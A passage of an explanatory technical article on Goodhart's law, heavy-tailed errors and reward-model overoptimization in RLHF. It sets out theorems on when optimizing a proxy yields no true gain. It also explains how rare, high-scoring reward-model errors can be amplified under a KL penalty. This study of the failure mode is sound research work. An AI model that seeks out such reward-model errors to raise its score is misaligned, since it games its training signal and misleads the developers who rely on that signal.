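# Heavy-tailed proxy errors and when optimizing a proxy yields no true gain

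## Proxy, true value, error and tails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it to guide their actions. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control events. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his remark alongside later, looser versions. The best known of these, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

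Neither wording of Goodhart's law helps anyone predict how much harm to expect. Some flawed measures keep yielding more of what people want however hard people optimize them, while others, no worse on ordinary cases, eventually yield nothing. Much of the difference comes from how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the law depends critically on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning the probabilities of the gap's most extreme values.

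### Scores and errors

A proxy is the score that someone actually optimizes. The true value is what they want the score to measure. With U for the proxy and V for the true value, the error X is whatever remains:

U = V + X

The EA Forum entry on Goodhart's law gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. Suppose a researcher has enough results for one paper but splits them into three incomplete ones. The promotion committee counts three papers (U = 3), but the research amounts to one (V = 1), so the error is two. A colleague with one sound paper has U = 1, V = 1 and no error, but loses the promotion to the first researcher.

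The same sum describes the training of language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces the base model, called the base policy in reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model's actions are the next pieces of text, so its policy amounts to a probability distribution over whole answers.

Developers then collect people's judgments of sample answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments by giving each answer a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust the base policy until its answers score higher. Here U is the reward model's score and V is how good the answer really is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that U and V always differ somewhat, because there is too little data and the human judges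 have biases.

That paper grew out of a forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), whose running example is a person rating research plans written by an AI system. In the comments, one of the post's authors sorts the reasons for a high rating into V and X. A plan may solve a real technical problem, which adds to V. It may also use sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, which raise only the rating and so belong to X.

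Defining the error as X = U − V requires no assumptions, since any two numbers have a difference. But three of the six theorems that Kwa and colleagues prove also assume that X is independent of V, so that knowing how good an answer is tells you nothing about how far off its score is. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate this assumption.

### Light and heavy tails

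The tail function of a quantity gives, for each number x, the probability that the quantity exceeds x. Two distributions can look alike in the middle but have very different tail functions at large x. The table gives the probability of being more than 3, 5 or 10 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution, an exponential distribution, and a power law whose tail function is 1/x³ for x above 1. The figures follow from the three formulas.

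| Distribution | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 741 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Exponential | 1 in 55 | 1 in 403 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Power law | 1 in 69 | 1 in 198 | 1 in 1,050 |

The exponential is more likely than the power law to produce a value as extreme as three standard deviations. At ten standard deviations, the power law is 57 times more likely to do so, so a modest sample can mislead about the tail.

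The three distributions differ in how quickly their tails thin with each further standard deviation. Of normal draws beyond four standard deviations, fewer than 1% also lie beyond five. For the exponential, the share is 37% and stays 37% from any starting point. For the power law, it is 62% at four standard deviations and rises towards 100% further out.

The formal definition makes the exponential the dividing line. Kwa and colleagues share it with Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, a set of lecture slides by the Caltech computer scientist Adam Wierman. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if, for every t above 0,

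exp(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

The factor exp(tx) grows exponentially, and its rate t can be any positive number, however small. An exponential tail, exp(−x), shrinks faster than some of these factors grow. With t = ½, the product is exp(−x/2), which shrinks to zero, so the exponential distribution is light-tailed. The power law's tail, 1/x³, shrinks more slowly than exp(tx) grows for every such t, so the power law is heavy-tailed. Lognormal distributions and those with tails like exp(−√x) are also heavy-tailed. Some statisticians reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, which would exclude the power law in the table.

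"Light-tailed" covers all other distributions, including both the exponential and the normal. But the normal tail falls faster than every exponential, and some of the reassuring theorems require an error with a tail that light.

Strictly speaking, no reward model has heavy-tailed scores. Its input texts are limited in length, so there are finitely many of them and the scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

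Simple processes can produce heavy tails. Adding many small independent influences tends to give a normal distribution, while multiplying them tends to give a heavy-tailed one. Wierman's shortest example is the product of two independent exponential draws, which is heavy-tailed even though each draw is light-tailed. The product exceeds x whenever both factors exceed √x, so if each factor has mean 1, the product exceeds x with probability at least exp(−2√x), which falls more slowly than any exponential.

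### A single big jump

Wierman asks his audience to imagine polling 50 students about their heights and their Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet and the followers to 1,025,000. The height total is probably large because many of the students are a little over six feet tall. The follower total is probably large because one student is a celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the first pattern the "conspiracy principle" and the second the "catastrophe principle", which probabilists also call the principle of a single big jump.

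When two independent standard normal draws have a large sum, both are usually large. Suppose they add up to 10. The probability density of a pair (a, b) is proportional to exp(−(a² + b²)/2), which gives exp(−25) for an even split of 5 and 5, and exp(−50) for 10 and 0. The even split is about 72 billion times more likely. The density falls by a larger factor with each further unit a draw moves from zero, so for a given total it is highest when the two draws are equal.

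Suppose two draws from the power law in the table add up to 20. The density of a pair is proportional to 1/(a⁴b⁴), which is 1/100,000,000 for a split of 10 and 10 and 1/130,321 for a split of 19 and 1, so the lopsided pair is 767 times more likely. At a total of 200, a split of 199 and 1 is more than six million times more likely than 100 and 100. As a draw grows, each further unit reduces its density by a smaller factor, so a large total most likely comes from one draw supplying nearly all of it. With exponential draws, the density is exp(−a − b), which depends only on the total, so every split is equally likely.

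Subexponential distributions are those for which the single big jump holds exactly in the limit. If X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X, then X is subexponential when

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞

The factor of 2 appears because either draw may be the large one. For large x, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds x is very nearly twice the chance that a given one does. If the sum exceeds x no more often than that, then large sums almost never come from two moderate draws. For exponential draws of mean 1, the sum is 1 + x times as likely to exceed x as a single draw is. This ratio grows without limit because moderate draws can combine into a large total in so many ways.

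The condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, although every heavy-tailed distribution in common use meets it. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) calls the same behaviour "black swan dominance". In the statistical literature, some authors use "subexponential" for nearly the opposite class, distributions whose tails fall at an exponential rate or faster.

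A proxy score is the sum of true value and error, and an optimizer looks for cases where that sum is large. When both are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes partly from each. Thomas's post gives a heavy-tailed example, in which both have densities proportional to exp(−√|x|). A very high score then comes almost entirely from true value or almost entirely from error, and the two are equally likely. If the 99th percentile of true value is only half that of error, error becomes the more likely source, and as the score increases, the extra true value it brings falls to zero.

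### Distance from the base policy

Developers who train on a reward model know that it is unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so they usually penalize the policy for moving away from the base policy. Their usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

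KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a base policy answers a greeting formally half the time and casually half the time, and training moves it to 90% formal and 10% casual, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If training changed nothing, the divergence would be zero. In RLHF, developers subtract β times the divergence from the average reward, so a larger β means a larger penalty per nat.

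The formula weights each logarithm by the new probability, so a rare outcome can become much more common while adding little to the divergence. If the base policy gives an answer once in a million times and training raises that to once in a thousand, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, a sixtieth of the divergence from the change in greetings. If a fault in the reward model gives this answer a score of a million, the average score rises by about a thousand. Whether such answers exist, and how high they score, depends on the tail of the error.

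### The name "catastrophic Goodhart"

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case in which optimization increases the proxy without limit while expected true value ends no higher than under the base policy. They set the base policy's average true value at zero, so in their notation V goes to zero as U goes to infinity. True value can rise before returning to zero, as in the worked example in Thomas's post, where it rises under mild selection and then falls as stronger selection increasingly favors error. Overoptimization is any fall in true value as the proxy keeps rising, whether or not the fall ends at the starting level.

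A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* liked the mathematics but objected to the word "catastrophic". The commenter wrote that the term should mean an outcome much worse than average, such as an AI system taking the world apart for its own purposes, and argued that ending up as badly off as if nobody had optimized is not very bad, since "it's where we started from!" A company such as OpenAI might even take the theorems as good news, a proof that the worst case does no harm.

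One author replied that they had considered this connotation and found no better name. They meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the standard machine learning term for a network losing one skill while it trains on another. Such a network does not become much worse than random at the lost skill. The author added that the starting point may be bad. If RLHF yields no more true value than the base model had, the developer has failed to make the model better aligned. For a far more capable system, doing no better than the prior might mean putting the world irreversibly into a random state.

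The reader is right about the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic". Manheim and Garrabrant describe excessive optimization as "ineffective or harmful", and catastrophic Goodhart is the ineffective case. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes earlier formal work as separating proxies that are useful to optimize from proxies whose optimization harms the goal. That division has no obvious place for a proxy that does neither.

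But the comfort that the reader feared a company might take would be false. In the post's model, true value cannot end below its starting level because error is independent of it. The authors say they left out the harmful cases for that reason, though they think those cases are more important overall. Without independence, true value could fall below its starting level. For any particular proxy, the name matters less than whether the combination of error and optimization method leaves no true gain.

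## Reading a single extreme score

Suppose a reward model scores nearly all answers between −3 and 3, but gives one answer a 10. That answer may be exceptionally good, or the reward model may have made an exceptionally large error. Someone who sees only the score has to judge how much of it reflects the answer's quality and how much reflects error.

A Bayesian starts from a prior, the distribution of true value among answers before scoring. For each possible true value v, they multiply the prior probability of v by the probability of the error u − v that would turn v into the observed score u. Rescaling these products gives the posterior, the distribution of true value given the score. Its mean, E[V | U = u], is the best single estimate of how good the answer is.

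A score of 10 could come from a true value of 2 with an error of 8, or from a true value of −2 with an error of 12. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 8 is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as an error of 12, so the score is overwhelming evidence for the higher value. If errors instead follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed with density proportional to 1/(1 + x²), an error of 8 is only 2.2 times as likely as an error of 12. At a score of 100, the ratio drops to 1.08, so the score is almost no evidence about which of the two values is right.

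### Outliers in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians first studied this problem when dealing with outliers, observations far from what the other evidence suggests. They commonly discarded these by a rule of thumb. Bruno de Finetti argued in *The Bayesian Approach to the Rejection of Outliers* (1961) that a Bayesian needs no such rule. Bayes' theorem uses every observation, and with a suitable error distribution it gives an outlier very little influence.

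Dennis Lindley discussed the question in 1968, and Philip Dawid gave general conditions in *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations* (1973). If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the prior, the posterior returns to the prior as the observation goes to infinity. If the prior has the heavier tail, the posterior follows the observation.

Dawid's case has one observation, which a Bayesian can compare only with the prior. Anthony O'Hagan's *On Outlier Rejection Phenomena in Bayes Inference* (1979) deals with samples of several measurements. If the errors are normal, moving one measurement further away shifts the estimate without limit. The Student-t distribution resembles a normal distribution in the middle but has power-law tails, which get heavier as its "degrees of freedom", k, decrease; the Cauchy is the case k = 1. If the errors are Student-t and enough of the other measurements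 agree, then as the outlier moves away, the posterior approaches the one they would have produced without it.

The later literature treats the prior and each observation as sources of information that may conflict. In a normal model, the posterior is a compromise between them, which may be implausible under both. In a heavy-tailed model, the posterior tends to stay close to one source. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) develops this approach with the single-big-jump distributions. The modeller gives the heavier tail to the source they trust less, so that source has less influence on the posterior when the two disagree.

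O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review the theory, which covers a range of models, starting with the simplest case of one observation of one unknown. They write that the results "do not begin to address" models as complex as those in routine use, but the simplest case is the relevant one for a single score.

### The estimate under a normal prior

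When the prior is normal, a short identity gives the estimate for any independent error. Let true value have mean 0, variance τ² and density p, and let the error have density f. The density of scores is then

m(u) = ∫ p(v) f(u − v) dv

and the posterior mean is

E[V | U = u] = ∫ v p(v) f(u − v) dv / m(u)

The normal density has slope p′(v) = −(v/τ²) p(v), so v p(v) equals −τ² p′(v). Substituting this into the numerator gives −τ² ∫ p′(v) f(u − v) dv. The integral is the slope of m at u, so

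E[V | U = u] = −τ² · m′(u)/m(u)

The fraction m′(u)/m(u) is the slope of log m, where m is the score density. The estimate is therefore large where the density falls steeply and small where it levels off.

With normal error of variance σ², log m is a downward parabola and the estimate is τ²u/(τ² + σ²), a fixed fraction of the score. Neyman (2023), in *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, illustrates this with a government programme that tests two thousand health interventions. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the noise in each trial. An intervention that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2. The trials are unbiased, meaning that repeated trials of an intervention would average out to its true quality, but the best estimate from a single trial is still half the score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the fraction is a tenth, and a score of 10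 implies an expected quality of 1.

Laplace error has density proportional to exp(−|x|/b), where b is its scale. At high scores, log m becomes a straight line with slope −1/b, so the estimate levels off at τ²/b. It never exceeds this value, even though Laplace error is light-tailed under the definition used here.

With Student-t error, the density of high scores falls like 1/uᵏ⁺¹. The slope of its logarithm is about −(k + 1)/u, so the estimate is about (k + 1)τ²/u, which shrinks towards zero as the score rises. The estimate also shrinks towards zero, but more slowly, when the error has tails that are heavy but thinner than these. For example, if the error density falls like exp(−√x), the estimate shrinks like τ²/(2√u).

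The table gives the estimates for a standard normal prior, with normal, Laplace and Cauchy errors of scale 1. The estimates are calculated from the identity, numerically in the Cauchy case.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

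If the error is Cauchy, the estimate of an answer's true quality peaks at about 0.75, for a score near 2.5. An answer that scores 10 is probably worse than one that scores 1.

The error's scale does not appear in (k + 1)τ²/u, so making the measurement more accurate on ordinary answers does not help here. If the Cauchy error is shrunk to a tenth of its width, half of all errors are smaller than 0.1 and the measurement is excellent for nearly every answer. The estimate at a score of 10 is still about 0.2, because a true value near 10 is so improbable under the normal prior that even a very rare error explains the score better.

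### When true value has the heavier tail

These results depend heavily on the normal prior. If the error is normal and the true value is not, the same algebra with the roles exchanged gives the expected error, −σ² · m′(u)/m(u). With a Cauchy true value and standard normal error, the expected error at a score of 10 is about 0.2, so the estimated true value is about 9.8.

A commenter on Neyman's essay says that a Cauchy distribution closely fits more than 20,000 effects in the Cochrane database of medical trials, once each effect is expressed relative to the uncertainty in its measurement. With that distribution as the prior, a reader should discount small effects heavily and very large ones hardly at all. Another commenter complained that Neyman's choice of distributions looked natural and inevitable when the opposite case was equally possible. That seems fair, because the answer depends on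 how the two tails compare.

If true value and error have the same distribution, then by symmetry the posterior mean of the true value is exactly half the score, whatever the tails. But half the score may be an unlikely value. When both are standard Cauchy and the score is 10, the posterior mean is 5, yet the posterior density at 0 or at 10 is nearly seven times the density at 5. The answer is probably either excellent or ordinary, rather than close to the mean.

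Neyman's discount also depends on the error being independent of the true value. A reply to the EA Forum copy of the essay describes a study that measures an intervention's short-term effects perfectly but leaves its long-term effects unknown. If the long-term effects average zero whatever the short-term effects are, the best estimate of the total effect is the measurement, with no discount. The error in that study is independent of the score, so it cannot be independent of the true value.

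### When a higher score lowers the estimate

A higher score always raises the estimate under normal error but eventually lowers it under Cauchy error. If the error density is log-concave, meaning that the slope of its logarithm never increases from left to right, a higher score never lowers the estimate. Normal, Laplace and uniform densities meet this condition. A heavy-tailed density cannot, because the logarithm of a log-concave density must eventually fall at least as fast as a straight line, which makes the tail exponential or lighter.

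We can see why the condition works by comparing a higher true value v₂ with a lower one v₁. After a score of u, the odds of v₂ against v₁ are the prior odds multiplied by f(u − v₂)/f(u − v₁). As u rises, the logarithm of this ratio changes at a rate equal to the slope of log f at u − v₂ minus its slope at u − v₁. This difference is never negative, because u − v₂ is less than u − v₁ and the slope of log f never increases from left to right when f is log-concave. Raising the score therefore shifts the odds towards v₂ or leaves them unchanged, a property called a monotone likelihood ratio. Since this holds for every pair of values, the posterior mean cannot fall as the score rises.

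Bradley Efron proved a theorem of this kind in 1965. As Oudghiri (2020) states it in *Generalizations of Efron's theorem*, if two independent quantities are both log-concave, then the expected value of any non-decreasing function of them, given their sum, never falls as the sum rises. For the estimate of true value alone, it is enough for the error to be log-concave, and the prior can have any shape, including a heavy-tailed one. This follows from Oudghiri's proof of a more general result, which uses the log-concavity of only the quantity that corresponds to the error here.

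Light-tailed noise does not guarantee that the estimate of the true value rises with the score, as another of Neyman's examples shows. Half the trials have noise of standard deviation 1 and half have noise of standard deviation 3, but the published results do not show which are which, so the reader must judge how noisy a trial was from its score. The chance that the score came from a quieter trial is 50% at a score of 2 and 8% at a score of 4. Past a score of about 2.6, the growing chance that the trial was noisy outweighs the higher score, and the estimate falls from a peak of about 0.64 to about 0.52 at 4.5. It does not regain its peak until the score passes 6.4. Both kinds of noise are normal and their mixture has a tail lighter than any exponential, but the mixture is not log-concave.

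In that example the estimate eventually recovers because the noise cannot exceed a known level. Neyman then removes the limit by letting the noise level follow a lognormal distribution, so a few trials may be extremely noisy. The estimate now peaks at a score of about 2.8, then falls as the score increases and never recovers. Even at the peak, the estimated quality is only 0.57, around the 72nd percentile, so no score would lead a reader to estimate that an intervention is in the top quarter.

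A heavy-tailed error can thus come from normal errors whose size is unknown. The Student-t distribution, for example, is what a normal distribution becomes when its variance is uncertain in a particular way. Someone who trusts a reward model's errors to be roughly normal may still face a heavy tail if the size of those errors varies enough between kinds of answers and they cannot tell which kind they are looking at.

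The same pattern may appear in judgments of people. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) models performance that depends on both ability and luck. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes the version in which early success reinforces itself, as when a song spreads by word of mouth. In this version, the strength of reinforcement varies more between performers than ability does. An extreme success is therefore a sign of strong reinforcement, much as an extreme trial result is a sign of a noisy trial, and performers just below the top have the highest expected ability.

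Liu and Tsay support the model with an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart from 1980 to 2008. After an act reached the Top 20, its next single peaked, on average, between positions 40 and 45. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. The next single's position is an imperfect measure of talent because it also depends on luck. But fame from a big hit should help the next single, so the finding is at least hard to reconcile with treating chart position as a simple ranking of ability.

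### Choosing by the raw score

Suppose three answers score 2.5, 10 and 100, with the normal prior and Cauchy error from the table. A Bayesian who knows both distributions discounts the scores to estimated true values of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.02, and so picks the first answer. An optimizer of the raw proxy picks the third.

Bayesian outlier theory therefore gives the expected true value of what an optimizer finds at each score, but not which scores it will find. Keeping every answer above a threshold averages these expected values over all the scores above it, while training under a KL penalty gives extra weight to high scores in proportion to exp(U/β). *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) applies the same reasoning to firms that survive many rounds of competition because of one lasting piece of luck.

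In principle, a developer could optimize the estimate E[V | U] instead of the score U. Among answers from the base policy that share an estimate of 0.5, the average true value is 0.5, so selecting for higher estimates yields more true value. When the error is log-concave, switching to the estimate leaves the ranking of answers unchanged apart from possible ties, because an answer with a higher score never has a lower estimate. Under heavy-tailed error, the switch can reverse the order of answers.

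However, the developer would have to know how heavy the tail is, and a modest sample of scores can be misleading about that. In a 2009 paper on clinical trials, Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi note that people may know a lot about the centre and spread of a prior but have very weak information about its tails, even though the size of the tail is crucial when the prior and the data conflict. They therefore recommend heavy-tailed priors, so that Bayes' theorem discards old information when it proves irrelevant to a new trial. This advice suits a statistician who trusts the new data more than the old. A developer who sees a score of 10 worries instead that the new score is misleading, and a heavy-tailed prior would lead them to believe it.

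## Keeping only the top scorers

A developer can keep only those of a model's answers that a reward model scores above a threshold t. This rule treats all of these answers equally, however far their scores exceed t, so the result depends on their average true value, E[V | U > t].

Kwa and colleagues study thresholds as an alternative to the KL penalty. They think the penalty models RLHF more realistically, but suggest that a threshold could describe an agent that picks at random among all the actions it finds acceptable.

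If error is independent of true value, as all the theorems below assume, the options that pass a threshold have an average true value of at least E[V], the average for all options. For example, among options whose error is 2, those that pass a threshold of 5 have true values above 3, so their average is at least that of all options with error 2, which by independence is E[V]. The same holds for every other error. It is harder to determine whether the average for options that pass stays above E[V] as the threshold t rises.

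Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa answered it in May 2023. They announced two theorems in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and proved them six days later in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, where they write that they had not seen the results elsewhere. These results became Theorems 5 and 6 of the 2024 paper.

### Subexponential error

Besides independence, Theorem 5 has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
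- X is subexponential, so that a large sum of two draws almost always comes from one of them.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, E[V | U > t] → E[V] as t → ∞, so options that score above a very high threshold are, on average, about as good as options picked at random.

The proof compares how easily different options pass. An option with true value v passes if its error exceeds t − v. Its chance of passing, relative to that of an option with true value 0, is

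Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t)

and the average among survivors is the ordinary average of V with each value reweighted by Q:

E[V | U > t] = ∫ v p(v) Q(v) dv / ∫ p(v) Q(v) dv

If the probability that the error exceeds x is proportional to 1/x³, an option with true value 3 is 2.9 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10 as an option with true value 0. At a threshold of 100 it is 1.1 times as likely, and at 1,000 it is less than 1% more likely. As the threshold rises, options with any two fixed true values become almost equally likely to pass.

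That alone does not prove the theorem, because V may also take extreme values, for which Q is far from 1. Kwa and colleagues therefore split the true values into four regions, using a cut-off h that grows with t, but slowly. They illustrate the split with t = 25 and h = 4:

- Below −4, an option needs an error above 29, so it passes less often than an option with true value 0. Because V has a finite mean, values this low contribute less and less to the average as h grows.
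- Between −4 and 4, Q is close to 1 throughout, because h grows slowly enough. This region eventually holds nearly all options, and selection hardly changes their distribution.
- Between 4 and 21, an option passes only if its true value and its error are both fairly large. Under the single big jump, large sums almost never arise this way. The probability shrinks faster than P(X > t)/t, while the true value stays below t, so the region's contribution to the average vanishes.
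- Above 21, an option can pass almost entirely on its own merit, and each one adds roughly t or more to the total. The third condition makes such options rarer than large errors by more than a factor of t, so their contribution vanishes as well.

A normal true value meets the third condition against any power-law or lognormal error, since its tail falls faster than either.

### Error lighter than every exponential

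Theorem 6 covers errors for which

P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

For a standard normal error, this ratio is 14% at t = 1 and under 1% at t = 4. Under the theorem, E[V | U > t] → ∞ for V with any kind of tail, as long as V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

The proof is short. Pick any level c, however high. An option with V below c needs an error above t − c. For an option with V above c + 1, an error of t − c − 1 is enough. So

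P(V < c | U > t) / P(V > c + 1 | U > t) ≤ [P(X > t − c)/P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c)/P(V > c + 1)]

As t rises, the first bracket goes to zero by assumption. The second is a fixed number, and it is finite because V has no upper bound. Survivors with V below c therefore become vanishingly rare compared with survivors above c + 1. Their average V also stays at or above E[V | V < c], because even among options below c, those with higher V are more likely to pass the threshold. The overall average must therefore eventually exceed c, however large c is.

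The condition on X is slightly stronger than having a tail lighter than every exponential, because it also rules out long flat stretches. A footnote in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes an error that takes only the values 0, 100, 200 and so on, with probabilities that fall extremely fast. Its tail function is flat between these values, for example from 101 to 102, so the ratio keeps returning to 1. The proof still works if the comparison uses a step of 101 instead of 1.

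Exponential errors meet neither theorem's conditions. They are not subexponential, and their ratio P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) is the same at every t.

### Correlation among the survivors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same kind of selection using correlation. They keep the top fraction α of options by score and ask whether higher scores still go with higher true values within that fraction. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation is near zero and strong Goodhart when it is negative. They measure a proxy's overall noise by the noise-to-signal ratio ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. Before selection, the correlation between proxy and true value is 1/√(1 + ε²).

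When true value and error are both normal, the correlation among survivors falls to zero, but very slowly, roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))). If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the true value's, the correlation is still about 0.7 when only one option in 5 × 10²¹ survives.

Selection can keep raising the average true value even as the correlation between score and true value fades. With ε = ½, the correlation is 0.89 over all options, 0.53 in the top 1% and 0.35 in the top millionth. Yet the average true value is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the top 1% and 4.4 in the top millionth. The correlation fades because the selected options' scores cluster just above the threshold, where modest errors can reorder them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" for cases where the proxy becomes uninformative among the selected options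 while their average true value keeps rising.

For exponential error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a true value that is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the threshold is above 1, every survivor needs some help from error. If the error's tail is exp(−λx), an option with true value v passes with probability

exp(−λ(t − v)) = exp(−λt) · exp(λv)

The threshold appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every option. Raising it from 2 to 3 therefore removes the same share of good options as of bad ones, so the mix of survivors stays the same. Their average true value levels off at 1/(1 − exp(−λ)) − 1/λ, and the correlation among them is zero. If the error is as spread out as the true value, the average is 0.74. Selecting further takes more effort but doesn't lower this average.

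The plateau also occurs when the true value is unbounded. With a normal true value of variance τ² and Laplace error of scale b, the survivors' average levels off at τ²/b, the same ceiling as for a single score. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize the results under independence by stating that a light-tailed true value with a light-tailed error always gives the benign outcome. That claim is too strong if "light-tailed" includes exponential tails, because the average then levels off below the best possible value.

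### Power-law error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's next case keeps the uniform true value but gives the error a density that falls like x^−3.5, so its tail function falls like x^−2.5. The proxy looks excellent because the noise-to-signal ratio is 1/256, which gives an overall correlation with the true value of 0.99999. The table compares the survivors' average true value under this error and under exponential error with the same ratio. Without selection, the average is 0.5.

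| Share kept | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999 | 0.934 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.999 | 0.813 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.999 | 0.661 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.999 | 0.568 |

These averages follow from the formulas for the two errors, with one correction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang misplace a factor of √12 when they set the error's scale, which makes their errors twelve times too large and the decline start too early. The curve has the same shape either way. As selection gets stricter, the average rises almost to the highest possible value, then gradually falls back to 0.5 in the limit, as Theorem 5 implies.

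When selection is no stricter than one in 1,000, these averages are too similar to tell the two errors apart. A developer who tested the proxy at that level would have no warning of what happens at one in 100 million.

During the decline, the correlation among survivors is negative, so the highest scorers tend to be slightly worse than those that barely passed. This happens because, among power-law errors that exceed x, the average excess over x is proportional to x. For the error in the table, it is x/1.5. If the threshold is 10, a worthless option (V = 0) needs an error above 10, and the errors that qualify average 16.7, which is also the option's average score. A perfect option (V = 1) passes more often because it needs an error above only 9, but the errors that qualify average 15, so its average score is only 16.

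With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same however high the bar is, so the correlation is exactly zero. With normal errors, the average overshoot shrinks as the bar rises. Better options need less error to clear the bar, so they overshoot by more on average, and the correlation stays positive.

A negative correlation is a poor measure of how much true value has been lost. In the table's example, the correlation is about −0.39 when one option in 2,000 survives, yet the survivors' average true value is still 0.998. When one in a billion survives, nearly all the gain is gone, but the correlation is back to about −0.04 because the errors are far larger than any difference in true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that for very small noise the correlation can get as low as about −½, when the error's density falls like 1/x⁴. They describe strong Goodhart as harmful, and further selection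 does reduce true value here, but the survivors never become worse than average.

### When true value is heavy-tailed too

The quality of research papers or business ideas may also follow a power law, so the highest scores can come from either exceptional quality or exceptionally large errors.

If true value has the heavier power-law tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation among survivors approaches 1. Nearly every survivor passes because its true value is high, so differences in score are mostly differences in true value. Theorem 5 gives a matching result with V and X exchanged. If the tail of true value is heavier by more than a factor of t, the average error among survivors returns to its level before selection, and selection raises only true value.

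El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation turns negative if the error has the heavier tail. But a slightly heavier tail is not enough to stop selection from raising average true value. Suppose the error has the tail 1/x³ and true value has the tail 1/x^3.5. At a threshold of 10,000, options that pass because of high true value are about a hundredth as common as those that pass because of error. Their average true value is 14,000, however, so the average over all survivors is about 140, compared with 1.4 before selection. At a threshold of a million, only about one survivor in 1,000 passes because of high true value, but the average over all survivors rises to about 1,400.

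The third condition of Theorem 5 excludes this case. As the threshold t rises, the share of survivors with high true value shrinks, while their true value grows in proportion to t. The average true value returns to its starting level only if that share shrinks faster than 1/t. For power laws, the exponents of the two tails must therefore differ by more than 1. If true value had the tail 1/x⁵, the few survivors with high true value at a threshold of 100 would add only about 0.01 to the average.

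The same boundary applies to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's correlation. Their formula contains a constant they assume is positive, but it is positive only when the exponents differ by more than 1. With a smaller difference, the correlation among survivors approaches zero from above.

If the two exponents are equal, large errors and large true values each account for a fixed share of the survivors at high thresholds. With tails like 1/x³ and errors twice as large as true values, errors beyond a high threshold t are eight times as common, so about one survivor in nine passes because of a high true value. The survivors' average true value grows in proportion to t. For thinner heavy tails, a difference in scale matters much more. In the exp(−√|x|) example from *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, doubling the scale of the error is enough for Theorem 5 to apply, because the ratio of the error's tail to the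 true value's tail then grows faster than any power of t.

Thomas and Kwa say they do not know whether the true quality of plans for AI alignment research is heavy-tailed. They advise finding a rating method with light-tailed errors. If error and true value V are independent, this is the safer choice, because Theorem 6 holds for any tail of V, whereas a heavy-tailed error is tolerable only if V has a comparably heavy tail.

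### How strict is too strict

Theorems 5 and 6 describe what happens as the threshold goes to infinity. Someone selecting from a thousand or a million options needs to know whether the decline starts within that range.

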